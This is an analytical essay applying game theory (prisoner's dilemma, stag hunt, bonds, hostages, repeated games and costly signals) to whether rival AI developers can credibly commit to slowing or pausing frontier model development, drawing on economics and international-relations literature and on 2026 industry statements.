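# Costly signals and verifiable commitments between competing AI developers

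## Why rival AI developers do not trust each other's promises

Companies competing to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could agree to limit how fast they go or how much risk they take. Each might accept such limits if it believed the others would keep to them, but it usually has little reason to believe this. A company gives up nothing by promising to slow down, it may profit from breaking the promise, and much of the relevant work happens in data centres that its competitors cannot enter. Economists have long studied the same problem in contracts between firms, and international relations scholars have studied it in treaties between hostile states.

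A developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level. The main American developers are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta, and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok). Chinese developers such as DeepSeek compete with them using somewhat less capable models.

A developer could promise its rivals that it will delay releasing a finished model, slow or postpone a training run (the long computation that produces a new model), meet a safety standard before going further, or admit inspectors. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* sets out what four of the companies' heads favoured in 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI both offered to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access close to an employee's. Musk wanted competitors to examine each other's models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google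 DeepMind proposed an industry standards body that would test new models and might eventually coordinate a slowdown. Meta, for example, could promise to hold a model back until it passed such a body's tests. The offers on training are vaguer. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Altman says development should be slower than it otherwise could be, but he does not say how much slower.

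*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September 2026 the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. A small game shows why deciding whether to act on each other's words is harder than agreeing on the aim.

### Two games

Suppose developers A and B have each promised to hold back, and each must now decide in private whether to do so or to race. Breaking the promise, openly or in secret, is called defection. If one races while the other holds back, the racer gets 5, because it takes the customers and the lead, and the other gets 0. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

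| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If developer B holds back, developer A gets 3 points by holding back and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. A does better by racing in both cases, so A doesn't need to guess what B will do. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

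Trusting B does not give A a reason to hold back. Let p be A's estimate of the chance that B will hold back. A then expects 3p from holding back and 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p, from racing. The advantage of racing is therefore 1 + p, which grows as A becomes more confident in B. A penalty of more than 2 for racing would reduce the payoff from racing to below 3 if the rival held back and below 0 if the rival raced, so holding back would be the better choice in either case.

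The 5, though, is right only if the winner gets to enjoy winning. A developer that hurries may lose control of its model or cause an accident that ruins the whole industry, itself included. Suppose this danger cuts the value of racing alone from 5 to 2 and the other numbers stay the same.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

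A's best choice now depends on p, the probability that B holds back. Holding back still yields 3p, while racing yields 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so holding back is better if B is more than 50% likely to do the same. This game is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but are each tempted to chase a hare alone. Neither developer gains by racing when the other holds back, so no penalty is needed to deter cheating. But both developers may still race and get 1 each, even though they would prefer the 3 they would get by both holding back, because each expects the other to race.

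*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three were at OpenAI, gives the condition in general form. A developer's payoff is a if both sides hold back, b if only it holds back, c if it races while its rival holds back, and d if both race. Holding back is rational when pa + (1 − p)b exceeds pc + (1 − p)d, so raising a or b, or lowering c or d, makes cooperation easier. In the stag hunt above, raising b from 0 to ½ lowers the required level of trust, p, from one half to one third. A developer can get some of that protection from a conditional commitment, a promise to pause only if named rivals verifiably do the same. It can also choose a milder limit. Amodei argues along these lines about a speed limit agreed between governments. The Los Angeles Times quotes him as saying that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat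 fast" sacrifices relatively little strategic advantage.

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of strategic scenarios for testing AI models, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, so different promises may involve different games. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which is mostly about states, argues that people overrate the case for racing. It starts from a prisoner's dilemma that pays 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. It then lowers mutual racing to 1 because racing adds to the risk of catastrophe, and racing alone to 3 because the winner may not gain lasting dominance. It concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This conclusion is weak, because racing alone now ties with mutual restraint and racing against a racer still beats holding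 back alone, so a player with the slightest doubt about its rival should race anyway. The payoff for racing alone has to fall below the payoff for mutual restraint before trusting a rival gives a developer a reason to hold back.

How much a developer can trust a rival's promise of restraint depends on how dangerous the race is. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that share the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind the paper mainly studies. When the risk is high, restraint is the only one, and at intermediate levels, both are possible. Developers who disagree about the risk may therefore disagree about which of these cases they are in.

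### The employees' statement

Developers' own staff describe the problem in similar terms. In July 2026, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement about the prospect that AI systems will soon do much of the research needed to build their successors. Progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. The statement says that industry, government and society may need the option to buy time, but that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for setting a common pace, which they believe do not yet exist.

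By 29 July the statement had 1,171 signatures, and Fudenberg and Koh put the number above 1,300 in September. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they asked for the ability to brake but did not call for a pause. They did not all agree. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panic.

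Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* calls the situation a "classic prisoner's dilemma" because everyone may be safer if all slow down, but anyone who slows alone risks defeat. That description fits both tables, since in each one mutual restraint beats mutual racing and holding back alone is the worst result. The tables differ only in what a developer gets by racing while the others hold back, which the statement does not address. Some of the signatories' personal comments are closer to the stag hunt. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that nobody will stop unilaterally and that "to survive, we must coordinate", which implies that the racers are in danger themselves. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, valued the statement for helping to create common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Common knowledge is useful in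 a stag hunt, where each side needs to know that the other would hold back too, but it does not remove the incentive to race in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Three obstacles

Even developers who would all gain from restraint have three reasons to doubt each other's promises: they cannot see each other's intentions, incentives may change after the promise, and they cannot observe much of the relevant conduct.

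**Hidden intentions.** A developer cannot tell which table its rival has in mind. A rival that fears disaster will hold back if it expects the other developer to do the same, but one that thinks the danger is small will race regardless of what it has promised. Askell and colleagues observe that cautious companies become less willing to cooperate because they expect less cautious ones to take advantage of them. If A fears disaster but thinks that B probably does not, A's estimate of p falls below one half and A races too.

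Asking B what it plans to do does not reveal its intentions. In both tables, a developer that plans to race does better when its rival holds back (5 instead of 1, or 2 instead of 1), so it has the same reason to promise restraint as a sincere developer. Such a promise is cheap talk, meaning that a developer loses nothing by making it or breaking it.

The reception of Amodei's essays shows how a company's call for a slowdown can look self-interested whether it is ahead or being caught. In September 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warned of a race to the bottom and argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Amodei's own company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. After Amodei's second essay in November, a Korean commentary, OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자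 죽이기?*, observed that the call came just as Google's new Gemini 4 was catching up. It also reported an accusation by David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council of science advisers, that Anthropic is lobbying for rules that would start at about a hundredth of the computation behind the leading models and so burden much smaller firms. A leader may want a slowdown to keep its lead, and a company whose rivals are catching up may want one to stop them. These suspicions do not prove Amodei insincere, and the essays alone cannot settle whether he is.

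A costly signal might persuade a rival when a promise does not. It is an act that reveals a party's intentions because a party with other intentions would not think it worth the sacrifice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's claim that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz replies that the company sometimes does the right thing at its own expense, sometimes does not, and is sometimes forced to act. The forced cases matter most to a rival trying to interpret the signal, because an act that a company could not avoid reveals nothing about what it wanted.

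**Incentives that change later.** Even if B knows that A sincerely means to hold back, B must still ask what A will want in six months. By then A may have a model well ahead of the field, or a safety technique that makes racing look less dangerous and moves the 2 in the second table back towards 5. The commitment problem is that others will not believe even a sincere promise if they can see that keeping it will later be against the promiser's interest. Investors can make this worse. In September Karpf described Anthropic as preparing to go public; the later OhmyNews commentary describes it as a listed company that must show its shareholders growth and owes more than $100 billion for computing and data centres. According to the Los Angeles Times, OpenAI put off its own listing for the year while it continued its work on safety, but it remains free to reverse that decision.

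A signal is weak protection against this because it shows only what the sender wants at the time. A credible commitment is a promise that others can see will be in the promiser's interest to keep. One way to make a promise credible is to give a hostage, which is something valuable that the promiser loses if it breaks the promise. A bond is a hostage in money. If each developer in the prisoner's dilemma deposits 2½ with a third party, and forfeits it by racing while the other holds back, the payoff from cheating drops from 5 to 2½, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint. Neither forfeits its deposit if both race, so each still gets 1. The game is now a stag hunt, in which holding back is the better choice if the rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. The bond removes the temptation to race against a rival that holds back, but each developer still needs to believe that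 its rival will hold back.

Anyone can check whether a developer has released a model, but a training run is much harder to observe, and a developer may be using a stronger model internally than any it has shown the public. Fudenberg and Koh add this to their model by keeping capabilities hidden for a fixed time until deployment. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a defector can build before its rival responds, and the harder it is to sustain restraint.

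The remedy is verification, in which another party checks whether a promise is being kept. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν από τις ΗΠΑ συντονισμό για τον ρυθμό ανάπτυξης της AI* (2026), Anthropic holds that a credible slowdown would need a verifiable international agreement, so that each participant could check on the others. The promise must also be specific enough to check. Askell and colleagues warn that when an agreement is unclear, there may be no clear line between keeping it and breaking it, and a promise to develop AI "responsibly" is very unclear. InfoCom says the parties would have to settle what triggers the slowdown, who certifies compliance and when the limits lift.

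Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish verification, which supplies information, from enforcement, which changes the payoffs. Each has limited use without the other. A developer that has put down a deposit will keep it if nobody can show that it cheated. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma with no penalty, the payoffs favor cheating even if an inspector would detect it. The inspector must also be independent of the company. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution said in an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times that outside auditing will remain voluntary and under the companies' control until they settle and publish the measures they are committing to.

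## Theory: hostages, bonds and repeated dealings

A developer can make a promise believable by arranging beforehand to lose something if it breaks the promise. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) set out the logic in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, and scholars now call the tactic tying one's hands. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls having the idea in graduate school and then seeing it at work during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

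*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) gives the example of a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. If he just says that he won't go higher, the seller has no reason to believe him. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. Buying at $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. A $3,000 forfeit would have been too small, because the buyer would still have gained by paying any price less than $17,000.

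This buyer binds himself to gain an advantage over the seller. A developer that promises restraint binds itself for its rival's benefit, a case Schelling treats separately. Corporations can make binding promises because they have a legal right to be sued. A company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money.

Schelling warns that parties who want an enforceable promise may have to leave out terms that nobody can define in practice. They may also have to base the bargain on something they can see instead of the thing they care about. A politician who buys votes in a secret ballot can't check how anyone voted, so he pays if he wins the election. Developers who worry about a rival's unreleased models might likewise have to define their limit in terms of chips, electricity or release dates.

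### What makes a good hostage

*Credible Commitments* (Williamson 1983) brought hostages into the economics of ordinary contracts, and *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (Williamson 1985) reworked the model. Suppose a supplier can serve a buyer most cheaply by building equipment that costs 100 and is useless for serving anyone else. If the buyer cancels its order, the supplier loses the 100, so it will charge a higher price to cover the risk or refuse to build. The buyer can get better terms by offering a hostage, something worth 100 that it gives up if it cancels. The buyer will then cancel only when the product is worth less to it than the remaining cost of production.

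The hostage's value to the buyer determines whether the buyer keeps its word, while its value to the supplier determines how well the supplier is compensated if the buyer doesn't. Money is valuable to both, but Williamson warns that a supplier that profits from the forfeit may provoke the breach. It can withhold information or cooperate only to the letter of the contract, which is hard to prove. It can also claim to have spent 100 on equipment when it spent much less. Williamson imagines a king who cherishes two daughters equally and must send one as a hostage. He should send the ugly one, because her captor will be less tempted to keep her. A hostage that its giver values highly and its holder has little use for is the least likely to be seized, but it doesn't compensate the holder for a breach.

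Developers would face the same conflict. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with its payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the deposit of 2½ that a cheat forfeits to a third party still leaves the developer that held back with 0. If the 2½ goes to the injured rival instead, the payoffs become:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 2½, 2½ |
| **A races** | 2½, 2½ | 1, 1 |

Holding back now gives A 3 instead of 2½ if B holds back, and 2½ instead of 1 if B races. A does better by holding back in both cases and no longer has to trust B. But B can now profit by falsely accusing A of cheating. If both hold back and B persuades the judge that A cheated, B collects 3 + 2½ = 5½, more than it could have made by racing. Paying the rival therefore makes sense only if the rival has no say in whether a breach occurred. Williamson suggests arbitration by knowledgeable outsiders, partly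 for this reason and partly because no contract foresees every dispute.

The holder must also know how much the hostage matters to its giver. Schelling observes that a king who sends his daughter to an enemy's court may be unable to convince the enemy that he doesn't really dislike her. The holder must also be willing to carry out the threat. In *The Hostage Problem*, Friedman describes the medieval English noble John Marshal, whose son was held hostage for his good conduct. Marshal refused to keep his word even to save his son, but the king was unwilling to kill the boy. Money avoids both difficulties, since everyone can see what it is worth and an escrow agent holding it for the parties loses nothing by paying it out.

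### How large a bond must be

*Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009) gives the basic condition for a simpler game, in which one party decides whether to trust another, who may then abuse the trust. If the second party can post a hostage first, it will do so and the first will trust it, provided the second values the hostage more than what it could gain by abusing the trust. In the developers' game, that gain is 5 − 3 = 2.

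A bond of 2 is enough only if inspectors are certain to catch a breach. If they catch a breach with probability q, a bond of size B costs a cheat qB on average. It deters a single defection when qB is at least 2, so B must be at least 2/q, which is 4 if inspectors catch 50% of breaches, 8 if they catch 25%, and 20 if they catch 10%.

False alarms raise the required bond further. Raub notes that an employer may lose what it spent on training an employee because the employee falls ill, rather than because he leaves for a better job. A developer could similarly exceed a limit by accident, or appear to. Let f be the chance that inspectors wrongly blame a developer that held back. Racing then adds only q − f to the chance of losing the bond, so the bond must be at least 2/(q − f). With q at 25% and f at 5%, the bond rises from 8 to 10, and an honest developer can expect to lose ½ from its payoff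 of 3. With f at 12½%, the bond rises to 16 and the expected loss to 2, which leaves the honest developer with 1, the same as in a race. So if forfeits go to an outsider, the scheme is worth joining only when inspectors are more than twice as likely to catch a real breach as to accuse an honest developer. If forfeits go to the rival, losses from false alarms cancel out on average, but the rival then has a reason to cause false alarms.

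Large bonds also tie up capital. If a deposit of 8 earns five percentage points a year less than the developer could earn elsewhere, the deposit costs the developer 0.4 a year, a fifth of the 2 that each side gains by moving from a race to mutual restraint. Nobody can pledge more than they have. Raub's simple model implies that people would willingly post hostages of any size, which Raub finds implausible. For example, contracts that make employees repay their training if they leave early usually cover only part of the cost.

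### What future dealings add

Companies that expect to deal with each other again have a reason to keep their word even without a bond. Schelling writes that trust often depends on each side recognizing that it would lose a long series of later agreements if it cheated once.

Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma every period, and each holds back until it sees the other race, then races in every later period. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of one point next period. It is below 1 because companies prefer money sooner and because the competition may end before the next period. If both hold back forever, each gets 3 per period, worth 3/(1 − δ) today. A company that races now gets 5 this period and 1 in each later period, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, that is, if δ is at least 0.5.

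This calculation assumes that A can race for only one period before B responds. If A can race unnoticed for n periods, it collects 5 in each of them, and the condition becomes δⁿ ≥ 0.5, meaning that a point received when the punishment begins must be worth at least half a point today. If detection takes four periods, δ must be at least about 0.84.

Ordinary impatience is unlikely to break this condition, because at an interest rate of 10% a year, a payment must be delayed about seven years to lose half its present value. A more serious problem is that the competition may end before a breach is discovered. If a breach would stay hidden for a year, and the developers think the contest will more likely than not end within that year, the threat of later punishment cannot deter them. The hidden period before deployment greatly weakens restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model for the same reason.

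A cheat that wins a lasting lead has even less to fear. Let w be what it earns per period once its rival has started racing too. So far w has been 1, as if the two were level again, but a developer whose stolen lead lets it build the next model faster may stay ahead however hard the rival races. The condition for restraint is then δⁿ ≥ 2/(5 − w), which gives these minimum discount factors:

| Periods before the rival responds | Cheat later earns 1 | Cheat later earns 2 | Cheat later earns 3 or more |
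|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | none is enough |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.90 | none is enough |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.97 | none is enough |

Once the cheat earns 3 under punishment, it does as well as it would have under restraint and also keeps its early gains, so punishment will not deter it, however patient it is. Raub calls a temptation too large for future sanctions to outweigh a "golden opportunity".

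Repeated dealings fail in a different way when both sides know the end date. In the last period neither side has future dealings to protect, so both race. Since both know this, neither has anything to protect in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Williamson points out that this is why agreements enforced only by the threat of ending them need an uncertain end date, whereas a hostage can support dealings of fixed length.

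A bond can deter cheating even if the injured rival can't catch up, but it has to outweigh the whole value of the lead. If δ is 0.9 and cheating earns 5 in the first period and 4 in every later one, defection is worth 41 and restraint 30, so the gain is 11. At a 25% chance of detection, the bond would have to be 44. The developer probably couldn't raise that much, since its entire future is worth only 30 if it keeps its promise. Where no such lead is at stake, a bond and the prospect of future dealings can deter cheating together. If δ is 0.4 and the rival responds after one period, restraint is worth 5 and defection about 5.67, so a bond of 0.67 is enough if detection is certain, compared with 2 in the one-off game.

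Schelling also suggests dividing a large temptation into small ones. If two people agree to give the Red Cross a million dollars each, whoever pays second may be tempted to keep the money. If they pay in small instalments, neither risks more than one instalment, and each can stop as soon as the other does. Developers could likewise hold back for a month at a time, or start with minor promises and move on to harder ones. This helps only if each can check one step before taking the next, so monthly steps give little protection against a breach that takes a year to discover. A breakthrough that comes all at once also cannot be divided into steps.

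### Promises that depend on the rival's conduct

Some measures would help if every leading company took them but would be costly and ineffective if only one did. AI Lab Watch, which tracks AI companies' safety practices, recommends that each company make conditional commitments to such measures and explain what would assure it that the others will act.

Suppose that A promises to do whatever B does, and can see B's choice before making its own. In the prisoner's dilemma, B can then expect 3 if it holds back and 1 if it races, so it should hold back. But once B has held back, A can take 5 by racing, and B will have foreseen this. Schelling shows that when players move in turn, the one who moves second must be able to make a binding promise.

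A's statement combines a threat to race if B races with a promise to hold back if B does. The threat is easy to believe, because racing against a racer gives A 1 instead of 0. The promise is harder to believe, because A gains by racing if B holds back. A conditional commitment therefore protects the developer that makes it from being left behind, but the rival needs a bond or the prospect of future dealings before it can rely on the promise. In the stag hunt, racing alone gives A only 2, so A has no reason to race if B holds back, and the conditional commitment is enough by itself.

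Two developers that make conditional promises can also wait for each other indefinitely. If A will hold back once B does, and B once A does, both can go on racing without breaking their word. They need a common starting date, or an outsider who announces that everyone has signed and the promises now apply. Adding more developers makes the condition harder to meet. If a developer's promise depends on four rivals, each independently 90% likely to comply, all four will comply only about 66% of the time. Naming fewer rivals improves those odds but leaves the developer exposed to any company it left out.

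### Binding oneself by helping a competitor

A seller can sometimes bind itself without any forfeit, by licensing a competitor to make its product. In the chip industry, such a competitor is called a second source. Suppose a manufacturer would have to spend 10 redesigning its product around a new chip that is worth 30 to it, and the chip maker promises a price of 15. Once the manufacturer has spent the 10, the chip maker could charge nearly 30, and a manufacturer that expects this won't start the redesign. Competition from a second source keeps the later price down. *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment* (Farrell and Gallini, 1988) shows that a monopolist can raise its own profits by committing in advance to such competition if customers' setup costs are large. If those costs are small, it can usually do as well without committing itself on price.

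In *Licensing to Enhance Demand for New Technologies*, Shepard (1987) applies the idea to quality, which the sellers in the model cannot set by contract. Buyers would not believe a single supplier's promise of high quality, but licensing a second supplier makes the promise credible because the two then have to compete on quality. Shepard finds that the resulting growth in demand can make licensing profitable even when it raises the industry's costs. Both results come from theoretical models, although Shepard took some assumptions from the semiconductor industry.

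This approach is attractive for AI because the chip maker gives away its power to profit from a breach, so nobody has to prove one. A developer could in principle agree that rivals may use any model it trains in violation of a limit. Its lead would then not last, and w would fall back towards 1. But this would spread the model that the limit was supposed to prevent, and a developer that had trained one secretly would be unlikely to disclose it. Customers also reward a chip maker for promising to face more competition by buying more from it, while developers that promise each other less competition may have no customer willing to pay for it.

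### What AI developers could put at stake

In one sense AI developers are already each other's hostages, as nuclear plant operators are, because an accident at one company could bring restrictions or lost business for all. But nobody chose the size of that stake, and it restrains only developers that expect an accident. If a developer deliberately offers a hostage, losing it should hurt the developer, but the holder should not be tempted to seize it, and a neutral party should decide when it is forfeited.

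Money in escrow comes closest. The parties can set the amount to match the chance of detection, and a bank that holds the deposit gains nothing if a developer forfeits it. The weak point is deciding whether a breach has happened, which requires a measurable limit and a judge whom neither side controls. The bank must also refuse to renegotiate. Schelling notes that in the house example the seller could pay the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from his bet, so the arrangement works better with an institution whose business depends on never granting such releases. No developer is publicly known to have deposited money that it would lose by breaking a promise to slow down, and it is uncertain whether courts would enforce such a bond.

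Schelling mentions that rival firms may exchange shares when they cannot make enforceable promises. If A and B swap a fraction s of their companies, each receives 1 − s of its own payoff and s of the other's. Mutual restraint still gives each 3, while racing alone gives the racer 5(1 − s). The temptation to race disappears only when s exceeds 40%, at which point the two companies are close to a merger. Cross-shareholdings have the advantage of needing no inspector. If A's racing damages B, A's shares in B lose value whether or not anyone finds out why. The agreement would have to stop A from selling the shares first.

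No such swap between leading developers is publicly known, but one-way stakes exist, such as the minority stake Google has held in Anthropic since 2023. A stake of this kind does not change Anthropic's choice, because its other owners keep the same fraction of whatever it earns. It gives Google a weak reason to avoid harming Anthropic. If the payoffs were those of the prisoner's dilemma and Google owned a share s of Anthropic, Google would get 3 + 3s from mutual restraint and 5 from racing alone, so it would need to own two-thirds of Anthropic to remove the temptation to race. Google bought the stake as an investment, and it is not publicly known to secure either company's promises.

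Rivals also sell each other computing capacity, as Google does to Anthropic. This capacity would be a valuable hostage, because a developer that lost it in the middle of a training run could lose months of work. But the supplier would be strongly tempted to cut it off, since doing so would slow a competitor and free the chips for the supplier's own use, though it would also lose the supplier a large customer and alarm the others. To serve as a hostage, the contract would need a clause letting an arbitrator, not the supplier, order the capacity withdrawn after a breach. No existing contract is publicly known to work this way.

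A developer's own data centres cannot serve as a hostage, because a company that has paid for its chips has a reason to keep them running. Williamson distinguishes irreversible investments that support cooperation from those that firms make to pre-empt a rival. A jointly controlled facility might do better. Schelling describes partners who tear a treasure map in half, or who let one carry the gun and the other the ammunition, so that neither can do without the other. Two developers could similarly train their largest models at a site that operates only with the consent of both. This would bind them only if each gave up so much of its own computing capacity that it could not race alone.

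## Theory: when a costly act reveals intentions

A bond changes what a developer gains by cheating, whatever its intentions. A costly act can instead show rivals what those intentions are. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence used hiring to work out when this is possible. Employers can see an applicant's degree but not their ability. If able people find studying easier than others do, a degree can require enough study that only they find it worth doing for the higher salary. Employers can then infer ability from the degree, even if the courses taught nothing useful. If studying were equally hard for everyone, employers would learn nothing even from an expensive degree, because anyone who wanted the higher salary would get one.

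### A delay that separates two developers

Suppose a developer delays a finished model to convince its rivals that it is cautious. If the rivals believe this, they hold back too, which is worth 10 to the developer. A cautious developer loses 2 for each month of delay, and a reckless one loses 5. The cautious developer loses less because it wanted some of the time for safety tests anyway and sees more danger in an early release.

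A delay of t months costs the cautious developer 2t and the reckless developer 5t. The cautious developer will therefore wait up to five months to gain 10, and the reckless one up to two, so any delay between two and five months separates them. A one-month delay reveals nothing, because the reckless developer would also accept a cost of 5 to gain 10. A six-month delay would convince everyone, but it would cost even the cautious developer 12, which is more than it would gain.

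Now suppose that customers prefer careful suppliers and give any developer that delays extra business worth 6, whatever its motives. The delay now brings in 16 instead of 10, so the reckless developer will wait up to 16/5 = 3.2 months, and the shortest convincing delay rises from 2 months to 3.2. The cautious developer can afford this because the extra business covers 6 of the 6.4 that the delay costs. But a rival now learns nothing from a three-month delay, which used to be conclusive. Safety measures that have commercial benefits, such as protecting a model from thieves or stopping a chatbot from embarrassing the companies that use it, reveal less about a developer's intentions than their cost suggests.

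So far we have assumed that being believed is worth the same to both developers, which probably makes them look easier to tell apart than they are. In the stag hunt and prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a cautious developer gains 2 when its rival holds back (3 instead of 1), while a reckless one gains 4 (5 instead of 1). If being believed is worth 10 to the cautious developer, it should therefore be worth about 20 to the reckless one, which will then wait up to four months. Without the customers' reward, only a delay of between four and five months separates them. If being believed is worth more than 25 to the reckless developer, no delay works, because any wait long enough to deter it would also deter the cautious one.

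### Four ways to pay

The political scientist James Fearon applied this reasoning to international crises in 1997. *International Institutions* (Martin 2010) recounts that he distinguished sinking costs from tying hands, which scholars had often confused. A leader who mobilises troops sinks a cost, because the money is gone whatever happens next. A leader who publicly vows to fight ties his hands, because voters may punish him for backing down. In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) explains that tying hands is attractive because a leader who means to keep his word never incurs the penalty for breaking it, whereas a sunk cost falls on honest and dishonest leaders alike.

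Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds two more kinds. The four differ in when the sender pays and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. For a developer that promises restraint, they might look like this:

| | The developer pays whatever it does later | The cost depends on what it does later |
|---|---|---|
| **It pays now** | Sunk cost: it delays a finished model | Reducible cost: it deposits money that it gets back if it keeps its promise |
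| **It pays later** | Instalment cost: it must fund outside inspectors every year | Tied hands: it owes a penalty if it breaks its promise |

Quek's example of a reducible cost is a government that builds bomb shelters. The shelters are expensive, but a government that does go to war recovers part of the expense through fewer deaths. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of cost made a signal more credible when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when it was low.

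Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applied the four mechanisms to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). They classify a public commitment to test models as tying hands, a large investment in testing facilities as a sunk cost, tracking how data centres use AI chips as an instalment cost, and designing models that people can interpret as a reducible cost. One of their three case studies covers companies that make language models and includes Anthropic's delayed release of Claude.

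The scheme is useful for sorting signals, but it doesn't show which of them would convince a rival. For example, CSET counts licensing and registration requirements as sunk costs. If the law imposes these requirements, both reckless and cautious developers have to meet them, so compliance doesn't reveal which developers would have met them voluntarily. Testing facilities and interpretable models may also help a company sell its products, which raises the same problem as the customers' reward of 6. An investment in safety is informative only to the extent that a reckless developer would not have made it.

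### How large a concession reassures

Fearon's leaders want their opponents to think them ready to fight, whereas a developer that promises restraint wants its rivals to trust that it will hold back. International relations scholars call this reassurance. Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) finds that costly signals can reassure if trustworthy parties will risk more for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones will. A concession has to be large enough that an untrustworthy party won't make it but small enough that a trustworthy one will.

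Suppose developers A and B must each decide whether to keep a preliminary limit before deciding whether to keep the main one. Each thinks the other is 25% likely to be cautious, with stag hunt payoffs, and 75% likely to be reckless, with prisoner's dilemma payoffs. Without the preliminary limit, both would race, because a cautious developer holds back only if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to hold back too.

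The preliminary limit's payoffs are those of the main limit multiplied by the preliminary limit's size. If both developers keep the preliminary limit, each believes the other is cautious and expects it to keep the main limit too. If either breaks it, both race. The table shows a developer's expected total payoff from the two limits, assuming that a cautious rival keeps the preliminary limit and a reckless one breaks it.

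| Size of the preliminary limit | Cautious, keeps it | Cautious, breaks it | Reckless, keeps it | Reckless, breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.88 | 1.63 | 2.38 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 2.18 | 2.13 | 2.68 | 2.80 |
| 1.5 | 2.63 | 2.88 | 3.13 | 4.00 |

When the preliminary limit is half the size of the main one, a reckless developer keeps it so that it can cheat on the main one, so keeping it doesn't show that a developer is cautious. When it is one and a half times the size, even a cautious developer breaks it, because its rival is too likely to take advantage. Only when it is between 0.8 and 1 times the size do cautious developers keep it and reckless ones break it. Two cautious developers can then recognise each other and go on to keep the main limit. With these payoffs, some preliminary limit will work as long as each developer thinks the other is at least 20% likely to be cautious. Without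 one, that figure would have to be at least 50%.

This complicates Schelling's advice to divide a large temptation into small instalments. Small steps reveal little, because an exploiter will behave well until the stakes are worth cheating for. Kydd later used the model to explain how Mikhail Gorbachev reassured suspicious Americans at the end of the Cold War. Gorbachev's withdrawals from Europe were dramatic and often unilateral, and an expansionist leader would not have made them. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested the model in the laboratory.

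Yoder thinks it is generally harder to reassure others than to convince an enemy that one will fight. A rising state with hostile aims has a strong incentive to cooperate while others can still hold it back, so its cooperation is weak evidence of what it will do once it is strong. A developer that is behind may cooperate for the same reason.

Reassuring a rival can also put an honest actor at a disadvantage. A state that disarms to calm one rival becomes more vulnerable to others, and a developer that pauses to reassure one competitor falls behind the rest. If honest developers therefore offer only weak signals, dishonest ones can easily copy them.

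Tying one's hands with a public promise is also less reliable here. Voters may punish a leader who backs down from a threat, but they are less likely to mind if he breaks a promise to a foreign rival, especially if the country gains by it. Shareholders might likewise be pleased if their company stopped holding back for its competitors' benefit. Employees who joined because of the promise might not be, so the promise would bind a developer more firmly if it could not easily replace them.

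A rival may also misread the reason for an act. Yoder gives the example of Nazi Germany, which claimed in the 1930s that it wanted only to reunite ethnic Germans. A developer may postpone a model because it is worried about safety, short of chips or still fixing a fault, but it will probably say it is being cautious in all three cases.

### Restraint by a state that could dominate

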